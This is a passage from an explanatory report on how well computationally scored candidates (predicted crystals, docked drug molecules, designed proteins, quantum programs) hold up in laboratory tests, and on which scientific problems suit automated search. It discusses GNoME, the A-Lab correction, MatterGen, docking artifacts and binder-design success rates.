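A search now proposes a new compound, AB, and the simulation gives it an energy of −335 meV, which is 15 meV below the mixture, so AB counts as stable. If its true energy is −310 meV, it lies 10 meV above the mixture and should break up. The 25 meV error is only 8 per cent of the formation energy, but it changes the result because stability depends on a small difference between large numbers. An error that shifts all three compounds equally cancels out, so comparisons between chemically similar compounds are more reliable.

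If errors in the comparison are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 meV, they will reverse a 15 meV margin 27 per cent of the time. The risk is higher for materials selected by a large search, because of the winner's curse.

Real calculations can differ by much more. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) compared three large public databases of DFT results: the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria. For Ti₂Pt₈Si, a compound of titanium, platinum and silicon, the predicted structure's energy is 5 meV below that of the competing mixture in OQMD and 90 meV above it in Alexandria. When the researchers melted the three elements together, they got other phases instead. Of the 31 compounds they studied that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable according to one and unstable according to another.

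### What the score leaves out

The hull describes perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. In a furnace, similar elements tend to mix at random on the same sites, because there are vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. Mixing two elements equally over a set of sites lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 for each atom on those sites, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is 76 meV. In the predicted compound TbSmSeO₂, the rare earths terbium and samarium make up two of every five atoms, so mixing them lowers the free energy by up to about 30 meV per atom, averaged over all atoms. The ordered crystal can be the more stable form at that temperature only if ordering saves more energy than this, which is unlikely for two elements so similar.

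The score also depends on which competing compounds are included. If nobody has calculated the energy of the compound that would actually form, the hull is too high and the candidate looks more stable than it is. A structure can also have a low energy but be "dynamically unstable", meaning that small vibrations would push its atoms into a different arrangement.

A stable crystal may still be impractical to make. The ingredients may react too slowly, or first form a different material that then persists. The stability test can also reject useful materials, because some last for years even though another arrangement of their atoms has less energy. One form of hafnium oxide, for example, holds an electric polarisation, which makes it interesting for computer memory. The 2026 study *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* puts this form about 50 meV per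 atom above the most stable one, so its search included structures up to about 100 meV above the hull.

Finally, stability does not show that a material is useful. A battery material also has to conduct ions and survive contact with the electrodes, and each of those properties needs a separate simulation, which has its own errors.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's GNoME, the largest search of this kind to attract wide attention. GNoME generated candidates mainly by swapping some or all of the atoms in known crystals for other elements. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, DFT calculations were used to check the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round.

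After six rounds, the network's average error had fallen from 21 to 11 meV per atom, and the share of its selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable had risen from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. Both figures measure agreement with DFT, so they show that the network had become a good substitute for DFT, but not how accurate DFT itself is.

The search considered more than a billion candidates and found 2.2 million crystals below the old hull. Many of these were unstable relative to other new crystals, so only 381,000 remained on the hull when it included the new crystals. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), called the remaining crystals stable materials that "could power future technologies".

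Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84 per cent of those with two or three elements stayed stable. They also found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. These matches are good evidence that the search can find real compounds, but 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

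### What chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) searched the published predictions for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

Their main objection was that many entries, including TbSmSeO₂, place nearly identical metals on separate sites. If those metals were mixed across the sites, the crystal would often be a minor variation on a known compound. This artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetric, and the list as a whole shows signs of it. The four most common symmetry types in the list, which cover about 34 per cent of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks one, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of known crystals.

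Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74 per cent of all entries could be traced this way, the chance of tracing all ten would be less than 5 per cent. A new composition in a known structure can still be a new compound, so this result casts more doubt on the list's originality than on its accuracy.

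Usefulness was another problem. About 41,700 of the 384,870 entries, or 11 per cent, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. Merchant and colleagues had highlighted 528 promising lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that their examples contain elements that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

They did find GNoME's overall compositions chemically credible and its underlying approach sound. In their view, DeepMind had published a list of proposed compounds, which would become materials only when someone showed that they had a use.

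### The A-Lab dispute

DeepMind's predictions appeared on the same day as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The A-Lab took its target compounds from the Materials Project. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software compared the pattern with the one expected from the target and changed the recipe if the synthesis had failed. The paper claimed that the lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

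In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 materials and concluded that none were new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which elements share crystal sites, which the A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered versions on its target list. Most of the rest were also misidentified or already known.

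Part of the error came from a second automated evaluator, the software that interpreted the X-ray patterns. Such software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. An incorrect model with less symmetry has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit as well as the correct model or better. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to show that known compounds, or mixtures of them, cannot explain the pattern equally well. The A-Lab's software had mainly checked whether the pattern fit the target material.

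In 2026 Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after reanalysing the patterns by hand. They stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also clarified that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected total as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

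The correction withdraws the claim that made the experiment famous, but it does not fully settle the disagreement over identification, because the A-Lab team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The experiment still shows that robots can carry out a long series of syntheses quickly. Even so, at 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

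### MatterGen's predicted and measured stiffness

Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) present in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, generates crystals to meet a target, such as a particular stiffness. It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness step by step, guided by the target. This can produce more candidates from the same number of simulations than screening a list. With 180 DFT calculations, MatterGen found 106 new candidates with extremely high stiffness, while screening found 40.

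Zeni and colleagues call a crystal stable if its energy is less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. When compared with the largest reference set, 75 per cent of MatterGen's crystals met that standard, but only 3 per cent lay below the hull. The 100 meV limit includes useful materials like the hafnium oxide described above, but also many crystals that will never form.

For a laboratory test, the researchers generated 8,192 crystal structures for each of four values of bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Automatic filters reduced these to 75, and experts chose four to make. One synthesis succeeded, producing TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the metals were disordered instead of in the predicted arrangement. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

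| Bulk modulus of TaCr₂O₆ | Gigapascals |
|---|---|
| Value requested | 200 |
| DFT prediction for the ordered crystal | 222 |
| Highest of four measurements | 169 |
| Average of four measurements | 158 |

Zeni and colleagues report a result within 20 per cent of the target, based on their highest measurement. They consider this the best estimate because gaps in the powder probably made the sample softer. The average measurement is 21 per cent below the target. Comparing the measurements with the DFT value is a better test of the simulation. The highest is 24 per cent below that value, and the average is 29 per cent below. Disorder in the crystal does not seem to explain the difference, since DFT gave 219 for two other arrangements that approximate the disordered crystal.

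The measured values also depend partly on DFT. The researchers measured a different kind of stiffness, Young's modulus E, and converted it with the formula

K = E / (3(1 − 2ν)),

where K is the bulk modulus and ν describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They took ν = 0.30 from DFT. If the true value were 0.25, the highest measurement would correspond to 135 gigapascals instead of 169.

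### Which of 34 predicted compounds formed?

In 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested more broadly whether materials selected by simulation exist. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together with an electric arc. They then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to form an ordered structure.

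Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal at the right composition, although two of these had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Ten formed a disordered relative of the target, and one formed another kind of mixed crystal. Eleven separated into several phases, and the researchers could not identify what the other four had formed. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the measurements could not show whether two of the "disordered" samples were actually ordered.

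Three of the eight successes turned out to be known already. One of them, YSnCu, was in the standard database of known crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". Only three of the eight, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new by the strictest standard, meaning they were ordered compounds whose compositions nobody had reported.

Eleven of the 34 targets had three properties that a computer can estimate beforehand: they lay below the OQMD hull, had a predicted chance of disorder under 20 per cent, and had at least one low-energy structure that was dynamically stable. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified this filter from the same 34 results, so it needs a test on new compounds before anyone can rely on a success rate of eight in eleven.

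An earlier experiment by Gautier's group supports the idea. The group worked within one well-understood chemical family and did its own calculations of the competing compounds. Of the 16 predicted compounds it tried, 15 formed as predicted and were new. The six that formed as nearly pure samples lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. That is about five times the typical margin of the Florida successes, and wide enough that an error of 25 meV does not matter.

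### How much survives in the laboratory?

The table compares these tests with two others that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe, by Narayan's group and Prein's group.

| Test | Tried | Made | What counts as made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | New, ordered compounds |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | Predicted sulfides and selenides |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | Includes partly disordered and known compounds |
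| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | Six reportedly known before |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1 | Disordered and known before |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Ordered compounds; three wholly new |

Much of the spread in success rates comes from how each study defines success. Di Gianluca and colleagues' rate would have risen from 24 per cent to 53 per cent, not far from the A-Lab's 63 per cent, if they had counted disordered relatives as successes, and fallen to 9 per cent if they had counted only wholly new compounds. The choice of targets also matters, as the gap between Gautier's and Narayan's results shows. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a compound that does not form in an arc melter might form by another method.

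MatterGen's sample fell roughly a quarter short of its predicted performance, but one sample of one property can't show how large the shortfall typically is. The GNoME, A-Lab and Florida results mainly concern whether compounds exist, so they don't show how many would outperform the materials people use now. Neither the GNoME paper nor the MatterGen paper reports a product that contains one of its crystals. Both appeared too early to show whether such products will follow, since a new material has to pass years of tests for cost, durability and large-scale manufacture before anyone sells it.

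## Do molecules and proteins that score well in software work in the laboratory?

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body and changing what it does. A computer can estimate how well a molecule will bind, so drug discovery can use this estimate as a proxy evaluator in large automated searches, similar to those for new crystals. Researchers can then make the best-scoring molecules and measure their binding.

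Chemists usually measure how strongly a molecule binds to a protein by the concentration at which it occupies half of the protein's binding sites, so a lower concentration means tighter binding. Molecules found early in drug discovery often bind at micromolar concentrations (millionths of a mole per litre), while many drugs bind at nanomolar concentrations, which are a thousand times lower.

### Three scores for binding

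Docking software tries a molecule in many positions inside a pocket of the protein. It scores each position with a quick formula for electrical attraction, close packing and the energy needed to displace water. The formula ignores most movement of the protein and water, so its scores are poor estimates of binding energy. For example, *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for molecules that block AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys some antibiotics. The molecules selected had scores below −83 kilocalories per mole, but the strongest inhibitor worked at a concentration of 220 nanomolar, which corresponds to a real binding energy of only about −9.

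Docking can still be useful if it ranks molecules in roughly the right order, but it often favours large ones. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* reports that scores improved with the number of atoms on every protein tested, with a rank correlation of up to 0.78. The same few large drugs ranked at the top of unrelated lists, while the small antibiotic trimethoprim, which is known to work, ranked in the middle. Developers often test docking by mixing known binders with decoys that should not bind. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks*, warn that tuning the software too closely to this test gives false confidence about real searches.

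A slower method simulates the movements of the atoms. It gradually switches off the molecule's interactions with its surroundings, once in the protein and once in water, and the difference between the two energies is the binding energy, ΔG. The binding concentration is

K = e^(ΔG/RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole therefore changes the predicted concentration about fivefold. These calculations take too much computing for billions of molecules, so researchers use them to recheck the best docking results.

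Protein designers use a third kind of score. A structure-prediction model such as AlphaFold2 takes the amino-acid sequences of the designed protein and its target, predicts how the two fit together, and estimates its own error. A design passes if the model places it where the designer intended and the estimated error is low. The score measures confidence in the predicted structure, not how strongly the design binds its target.

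*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes a large test of this filter. For each target, the researchers generated about 2 million designs and chose about 20,000 to make. They selected roughly 15,000 using older, physics-based filters and 5,000 using several measures, including an AlphaFold2 error estimate below 10 ångströms. Baker Lab's *Deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* (2023) reports that assessing designs with structure-prediction models raised the success rate tenfold from a very low base, since earlier methods generally succeeded with fewer than 1 per cent of designs.

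### How many designed proteins bind?

Success rates have since risen a great deal. BindCraft, a free program that uses AlphaFold2 both to generate proteins and to judge them, had success rates of 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target, according to *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025). When other researchers used it without adjustments to design short peptides, it produced confirmed binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but none for the immune proteins PD-1 and PD-L1, according to *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*.

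General-purpose AI models can now run such programs themselves. Anthropic had Claude design proteins for 16 targets. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, measured the designs without knowing which Claude model had made each one. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 95 per cent could be produced and 354 bound to their targets. Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports hit rates of 26.7 and 22.6 per cent for two Claude models that worked on all the targets in one session, and 35.1 per cent when Claude worked on each target separately.

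Some of the targets had been used in open contests. Pharmaphorum reports that on most of these targets, Claude had a higher hit rate than the human contestants, and its best design bound more tightly than the winning entry. However, Claude had access to the entries from four of the six contests, which weakens the comparison.

The table shows why headline success rates are hard to compare. It includes three other recent design systems and a large competition described below.

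| Test | Designs tested | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,320 for 15 targets | 354 designs (27%) | Measurable binding |
| *BoltzGen* | Up to 15 for each of 9 targets | 6 targets (about 66%) | At least one nanomolar binder for a target |
| NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* | Over a million for 127 targets | 86 or 115 targets | At least one binder for a target |
| *ProteoCraft* (2026) | 9 nanobodies for one target | 4 designs (44%) | Binding, among designs that cells could produce |
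| Bits to Binders | 12,000 for one target | 707 designs (6%) | Target-specific growth of immune cells |

A success rate per target can be much higher than a success rate per design. If every design had a 7 per cent chance of binding, testing 15 designs would give a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. BoltzGen's result is still impressive, because its targets were unlike any protein in the public database with a known binding partner. NVIDIA's two totals come from separate accounts of its work.

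Getting a design to bind tightly is even harder. In a contest to design proteins that bind EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, 130 people submitted 1,131 designs and Adaptyv Bio tested 400. Only two bound more tightly than the approved drug cetuximab, according to *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* by Cradle, one of the winners.

### A competition with 12,000 designs

The Bits to Binders competition tested whether designed proteins could function in living cells. CAR-T therapy gives a patient's immune cells an artificial receptor that recognises cancer cells. Teams designed the part of the receptor that binds CD20, a protein on the surface of lymphoma cells. The organisers put all the designs into immune cells and grew them for two weeks, with and without cancer cells (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026, *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*). A design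 counted as a hit if the cells carrying it became at least twice as common when CD20 was present.

The 28 teams had hit rates from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. The choice of software explains only part of this range. Among teams that relied mainly on RFdiffusion to generate shapes and ProteinMPNN to choose the amino acids, rates still varied from 0.6 to 8.2 per cent.

Each team had also ranked its own designs, mostly by structural confidence and similar scores. No team's ranking correlated significantly and positively with success, and two teams' rankings had a significant negative correlation. Kosonocky and colleagues suggest that moderate binding may work best in a CAR-T cell, because very tight binding can exhaust the cell. Another likely reason, as with Google's chip layouts, is that the teams had already discarded the designs with poor scores.

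Over 40 per cent of the designs did not show up reliably after the growth test, probably because the cells could not make a working receptor, not because the designs bound poorly. The share was 54 per cent for designs made with ProteinMPNN or a variant of it, but only 2 per cent for the others. The missing designs often had long stretches of just two amino acids, lysine and glutamate, which may interrupt protein production in the cell. Predicting a finished protein's shape does not show whether a cell can make it. Despite these failures, teams that used ProteinMPNN had about twice the hit rate of the rest.

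The organisers then tested the ten best distinct designs one at a time. Seven activated the immune cells, and four of those killed cells with CD20 significantly more than cells without it. The figure of 707 hits is therefore probably too high.

### Do larger libraries give better molecules?

Chemical suppliers list almost 100 billion small molecules that they can make to order. Docking more of them finds molecules with better scores, which improve roughly with the logarithm of the number docked. The best evidence on whether the molecules themselves also improve comes from three searches for AmpC inhibitors.

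*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search that docked 99 million molecules and tested 44 in the laboratory with a later one that docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. It reports that the hit rate doubled in the second search, that the inhibitors were more potent and that hit rates rose steadily with docking score. The second search also found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because the researchers tested 35 times as many molecules.

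In the third search, Mailhot and colleagues used a library of 13.2 billion molecules. Of the 241 they tested, 106 blocked AmpC at concentrations below 400 micromolar, but only 24 did so below 10 micromolar. They report hit rates of 2, 25 and 37 per cent for the three searches, though the 2 per cent represents a single hit among 44 molecules. The rise from 2 to 25 per cent does not fit the earlier report that the rate doubled, perhaps because the two papers define a hit differently.

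For a more reliable comparison, Mailhot and colleagues took 187 tested molecules from each of the two larger searches and counted the inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar. The library of 13.2 billion molecules gave 27 and the library of 1.7 billion gave 11, so a library about eight times larger gave about two and a half times as many good inhibitors. Its best inhibitor was also about four times as strong, at 220 nanomolar compared with 860. Some of the gain may come from experience, since the group has worked on AmpC for years and people helped choose the molecules in both searches.

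In a search for molecules that bind the cannabinoid receptor CB2, a library of 2.6 billion molecules also gave more potent ones than a library of 7 million. But *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* notes that the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, too few for a firm comparison.

ChemSTEP, a method from Mailhot and colleagues, can search a larger library by docking only a small part of it. It docks a random sample, picks 100 high-scoring but dissimilar molecules, and docks others that resemble them. It then picks 100 more from the results and repeats. After docking 0.1 per cent of the 13.2 billion molecules in the library, it had found about 75 per cent of the top-scoring ones, and after 0.5 per cent it had found 92 per cent. The researchers could check this because they had separately docked all 360 million negatively charged molecules in the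 library, the only kind likely to block AmpC. They estimate that 5,000 processors could search a trillion molecules in less than a month. At that scale, making and testing the molecules limits the search more than computing does.

### Molecules that cheat the score

Larger libraries also contain more molecules that score well because of an error in the scoring formula. According to Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, these molecules are rare but can make up a growing share of the top results. The same problem occurs when a search finds the rare program that triggers a bug in its evaluator.

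In Mailhot and colleagues' experience, molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring start to appear among the top one in a million. That range contains 99 molecules in a library of 99 million, but 13,200 in a library of 13.2 billion, far more than most laboratories could test. Someone who tested only the highest scorers from the larger library would therefore choose every molecule from the range where these false high scores are most common. Mailhot and colleagues instead chose molecules to test from across the top one in 250,000, a range of about 50,000 molecules.

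Another defence is to rescore the top molecules by a method that makes different mistakes. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC, using a different treatment of water and the slower binding-energy calculations described above. The researchers made 128 molecules with high docking scores, including 39 that rescoring had flagged as likely false positives. None of the 39 had a detectable effect on AmpC, while 57 per cent of the other 89 blocked it. The extra computing was clearly worthwhile here. The test covered one enzyme, although the filter had also worked on past results for nine targets.

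### Using laboratory results to improve the score

Laboratory results can correct a score as well as test it. Researchers can measure a batch of candidates, train a model to predict the measurements, use it to choose the next batch, and repeat. They include some candidates for which the model's predictions are uncertain, because measuring those improves the model most. Failures are as important as successes, since a model trained only on molecules that bind cannot learn what prevents binding.

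A simpler version changes the selection rule and leaves the score alone. The AmpC searches worked this way:

| Round | Molecules docked | Molecules tested | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 million | 44 | Baseline for the next search |
| 2 | 1.7 billion | 1,521 | Showed that the hit rate levelled off at about the top one in 250,000 |
| 3 | 360 million, drawn from a library of 13.2 billion | 241 | Used that level as the cutoff; 44% were active below 400 micromolar |

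The researchers could set a cutoff from the second round only because it had 1,521 results. When they drew smaller samples from those results, the hit rate stabilised only after several hundred tests. If the true hit rate were 10 per cent, a batch of 44 would often give anything from 1 to 19 per cent. Retraining a score on a batch that small could easily fit it to chance variation.

Protein designers have begun to use past results in a similar way. Anthropic had Claude compare filters on 3,532 designs that other researchers had already tested, 391 of which bound. Combining two structure-prediction models worked best. Kosonocky and colleagues calculated over 400 properties of the competition designs and found a set of filters that would have nearly doubled the success rate. With so many properties to choose from, some will fit the results by luck, so the filters need to be tested on new designs.

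### From binding to a working drug

A drug also has to avoid binding to other proteins, reach the right part of the body, be safe for the patient and withstand large-scale manufacture. Researchers can simulate some of these properties separately, but no program can reliably score the whole drug. Selectivity alone is a serious problem. When NVIDIA tested its designed proteins against all 127 targets, it found unintended binding for every target.

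The hardest thing to predict is whether a drug helps patients. About 12 per cent of drug candidates that enter human trials are approved, a rate that has changed little in decades. Some companies now try to simulate clinical trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted the outcomes of five of six trials before the results were known. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time.

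No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning.

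AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule for a drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that in a mid-stage trial of only 71 patients, lung capacity improved more at higher doses. Other AI-identified drugs have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial.

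AI-designed drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but Bilodeau (2026) cautions in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage may not last. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI advanced 45 per cent of their drugs from phase 2, where drugs first have to show signs of working, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, though the data are limited. If that gap held and nothing else changed, the overall approval rate would rise from 12 per cent to about 19 per cent.

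Clinical results could in principle also be used to retrain the scoring software, but they arrive slowly. A phase 3 trial takes one to four years and usually tests a single drug.

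## Which scientific and engineering problems suit this kind of search?

Automated search needs an evaluator faster than a clinical trial, but speed alone is not enough. A problem suits the method if it meets five conditions, each of which follows from a step in the search loop.

### Five conditions

The search returns the candidate with the best score, so the score has to match the goal. A hospital that searched for the discharge policy with the shortest average stay would probably find one that sends patients home too early, and more computing power would make this worse.

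The search also has to score many candidates, so each evaluation must take little time and few resources. Finding ways to charge batteries quickly doesn't meet this condition, because charging and discharging a cell 100 times takes about four days and gives only an early estimate of how long the cell will last.

The evaluator should give higher scores for partial progress, because otherwise the search has no basis for choosing which failed attempts to build on. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key is hopeless for this reason. A key with one wrong bit produces output as unreadable as a key with sixty wrong bits, so the search has to try keys blindly. A thousand machines that each tested a billion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

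People must also be able to detect when a search has exploited a flaw in its evaluator. Suppose a language model grades essays for insight and a search looks for the essay with the highest grade. The winning essay may score well because of the model's biases rather than its insight. Readers would disagree about which essays were insightful, so there would be no independent way to tell.

Finally, the generator has to be able to produce good answers. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 research problems that people or AI systems had recently solved, each stated formally in Lean. Two separate checkers graded the proofs. Without internet access, no agent solved more than seven of the 40, and most successes came from the same three problems, which have short solutions. With internet access, the best agent solved 27, but the agents nearly always found the published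 solution first. Some failures may have come from stopping too early, because agents often gave up on hard problems before their time ran out.

A search can sometimes make up for a missing condition. For example, an unfinished formal proof earns no partial credit, but a trained model can guide the search, as in AlphaProof. A better model may also find answers that an older one could not. A score that doesn't match the goal is harder to work around, because nothing else in the loop contains information about what people want.

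### How many evaluations can a budget buy?

A thousand machines can run 86.4 million one-second evaluations a day. If each evaluation takes 100 machine-hours, they can run only 240 a day. Evaluating 5,000 candidates would take five seconds in the first case and about three weeks in the second.

Real evaluators vary even more than this. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists all the times in the table except the two-week laboratory cycle, which is an illustration. The last column assumes that each round must wait for the previous round's results.

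| Evaluation | Time for one candidate | Candidates a day with 1,000 machines or cells | Successive rounds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 123 billion | Limited by the generator |
| Check 593 touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | 139 million | Limited by the generator |
| Simulate light in a small 3D cavity | 10 hours | 2,400 | 876 |
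| Simulate a network of 6,144 computers | 11–27 hours | 890–2,180 | 324–796 |
| Cycle a battery cell 100 times | 4 days | 250 | 91 |
| Make and test a sample in a laboratory | 2 weeks | Depends on the laboratory | 26 |

For the two mathematical checks, the language model takes far longer to write a candidate than the evaluator takes to score it. For the others, the evaluator limits the speed of the search. A laboratory that tests a thousand samples in each two-week cycle gets 26,000 results a year, but only 26 chances to learn from one batch before choosing the next. With two-week cycles, 15 successive improvements, like those behind AlphaEvolve's matrix programs, would take about seven months even if every step succeeded.

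### Comparing fields

The table compares nine fields against the conditions. The entries are rough judgements, and individual problems can differ a lot from the rest of their field.

| Field | Does the score match the goal? | Time per evaluation | Partial credit? | Can people catch exploits? | Can generators reach good answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial constructions | Yes | Usually seconds | Usually | Yes, with exact checks | Often |
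| Formal proof | Yes, if the statement is right | Seconds to minutes | Little | Mostly | Contest problems, but few open ones |
| GPU kernels | Speed yes, correctness partly | Seconds | Yes | Mostly, with stricter tests | Sometimes |
| Circuits | Logic yes, layout partly | Seconds to hours | Yes | Logic yes, layout less surely | Often |
| Crystals | Estimates stability, not usefulness | Hours in simulation, weeks in a laboratory | Yes | Only in a laboratory | Yes, among many false leads |
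| Protein binders | Predicts structure, not function | Minutes in software, weeks in a laboratory | Yes | Only in a laboratory | Often, for binding alone |
| Clinical medicine | Yes, in well-designed trials | Years | Some | Slowly | Rarely |
| Social policy | People disagree on the goal | Years | Noisy | Rarely | Unknown |
| Theory-building | No agreed score | Months to decades | Unclear | Only by expert judgement | Rarely so far |

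Crystal and binder designs score well in software, but many of the top scorers have failed laboratory tests. Medicine has a trustworthy evaluator that is too slow for a large search. Social policy has a deeper problem, because even with a perfect simulator of an economy, people would still have to decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

Part of a field can suit search even if the whole field does not. A city could search for ambulance positions that minimise response times on past emergency calls, then test the result on later calls. It could not use the same method to decide whether to spend money on ambulances or clinics.

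### Can people build the missing evaluator?

A field can move up the table if somebody builds a better evaluator. This is feasible in mathematics, but much work remains. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 research problems, most of them open or of uncertain status, and found that only 16 per cent came with a statement in Lean. For a test set of 200, they took 93 statements from an existing collection, adapted 47 and wrote 60 themselves. AI agents then reviewed every statement twice, once against the original source and once for technical errors.

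For some mathematical problems, a short program can check an answer without a formal proof. Wang and colleagues built a test from such problems, most of them unsolved. AI agents compiled a long list of candidates, and experts narrowed it to those that could be checked this way. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results among these problems.

Only 802 of the problems that Yao and colleagues collected, or 7 per cent, come from outside mathematics. This is partly because mathematicians tend to publish lists of open problems. But a physicist who wants an exact evaluator also has to specify the physical system and the acceptable error in a form that a computer can check.

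### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

In a study at Google in November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues built an exact evaluator for quantum computing, a field that had lacked one. Their study is the clearest example of this approach.

A quantum program manipulates qubits, the quantum version of bits. An ordinary computer simulating n qubits generally must track 2ⁿ numbers. One of the problems in the study needs 3,948 qubits just to describe its particles, which would mean about 10¹¹⁸⁸ numbers, too many for any computer to store. Quantum hardware cannot test the programs either. Many useful applications need between a billion and a million billion operations, while early error-corrected machines should manage about a million. Earlier AI searches were therefore limited to small programs or to restricted types that ordinary computers can simulate.

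#### Writing the specification

The researchers replaced testing with proof by building a Lean library for reasoning about quantum programs, based on an older method called Hoare logic. A statement in this logic consists of a program, a condition that holds before it runs, and a condition that must hold afterwards. The proof works backwards from the final condition. For example, if x must be at least 10 after a program adds 3 to it, then x must be at least 7 before. The quantum version works the same way, except that a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1.

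One specification concerns nuclear fusion. Hydrogen fuel ignites only if fast alpha particles leave enough of their energy in it, and a quantum computer could calculate how quickly they slow down. The model contains one alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. A circuit W must satisfy

‖W(ψ ⊗ 0) − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)ψ) ⊗ 0‖ ≤ 0.01

for every physically allowed state ψ. Here H describes the energy of the system, e^(−iHt)ψ is its exact state after time t, 0 is the blank state of the spare working qubits, and φ is a phase with no physical effect. In words, the circuit must give nearly the right final state and leave its working qubits blank. There are infinitely many such states, so no set of tests could establish this, but a proof can.

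The agents had to fill in the circuit, the number of spare qubits, the cost, and proofs that both the circuit and the cost were correct. The cost was Q × T, where Q is the number of qubits and T is the number of "T gates", operations that need a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. A separate verifier then rebuilt each submission and compared it with the frozen specification, as described in the section on machine-checked proofs.

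#### What the agents found

Teams of agents running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model searched for cheaper programs. The table shows the four problems scored by Q × T.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290-fold |
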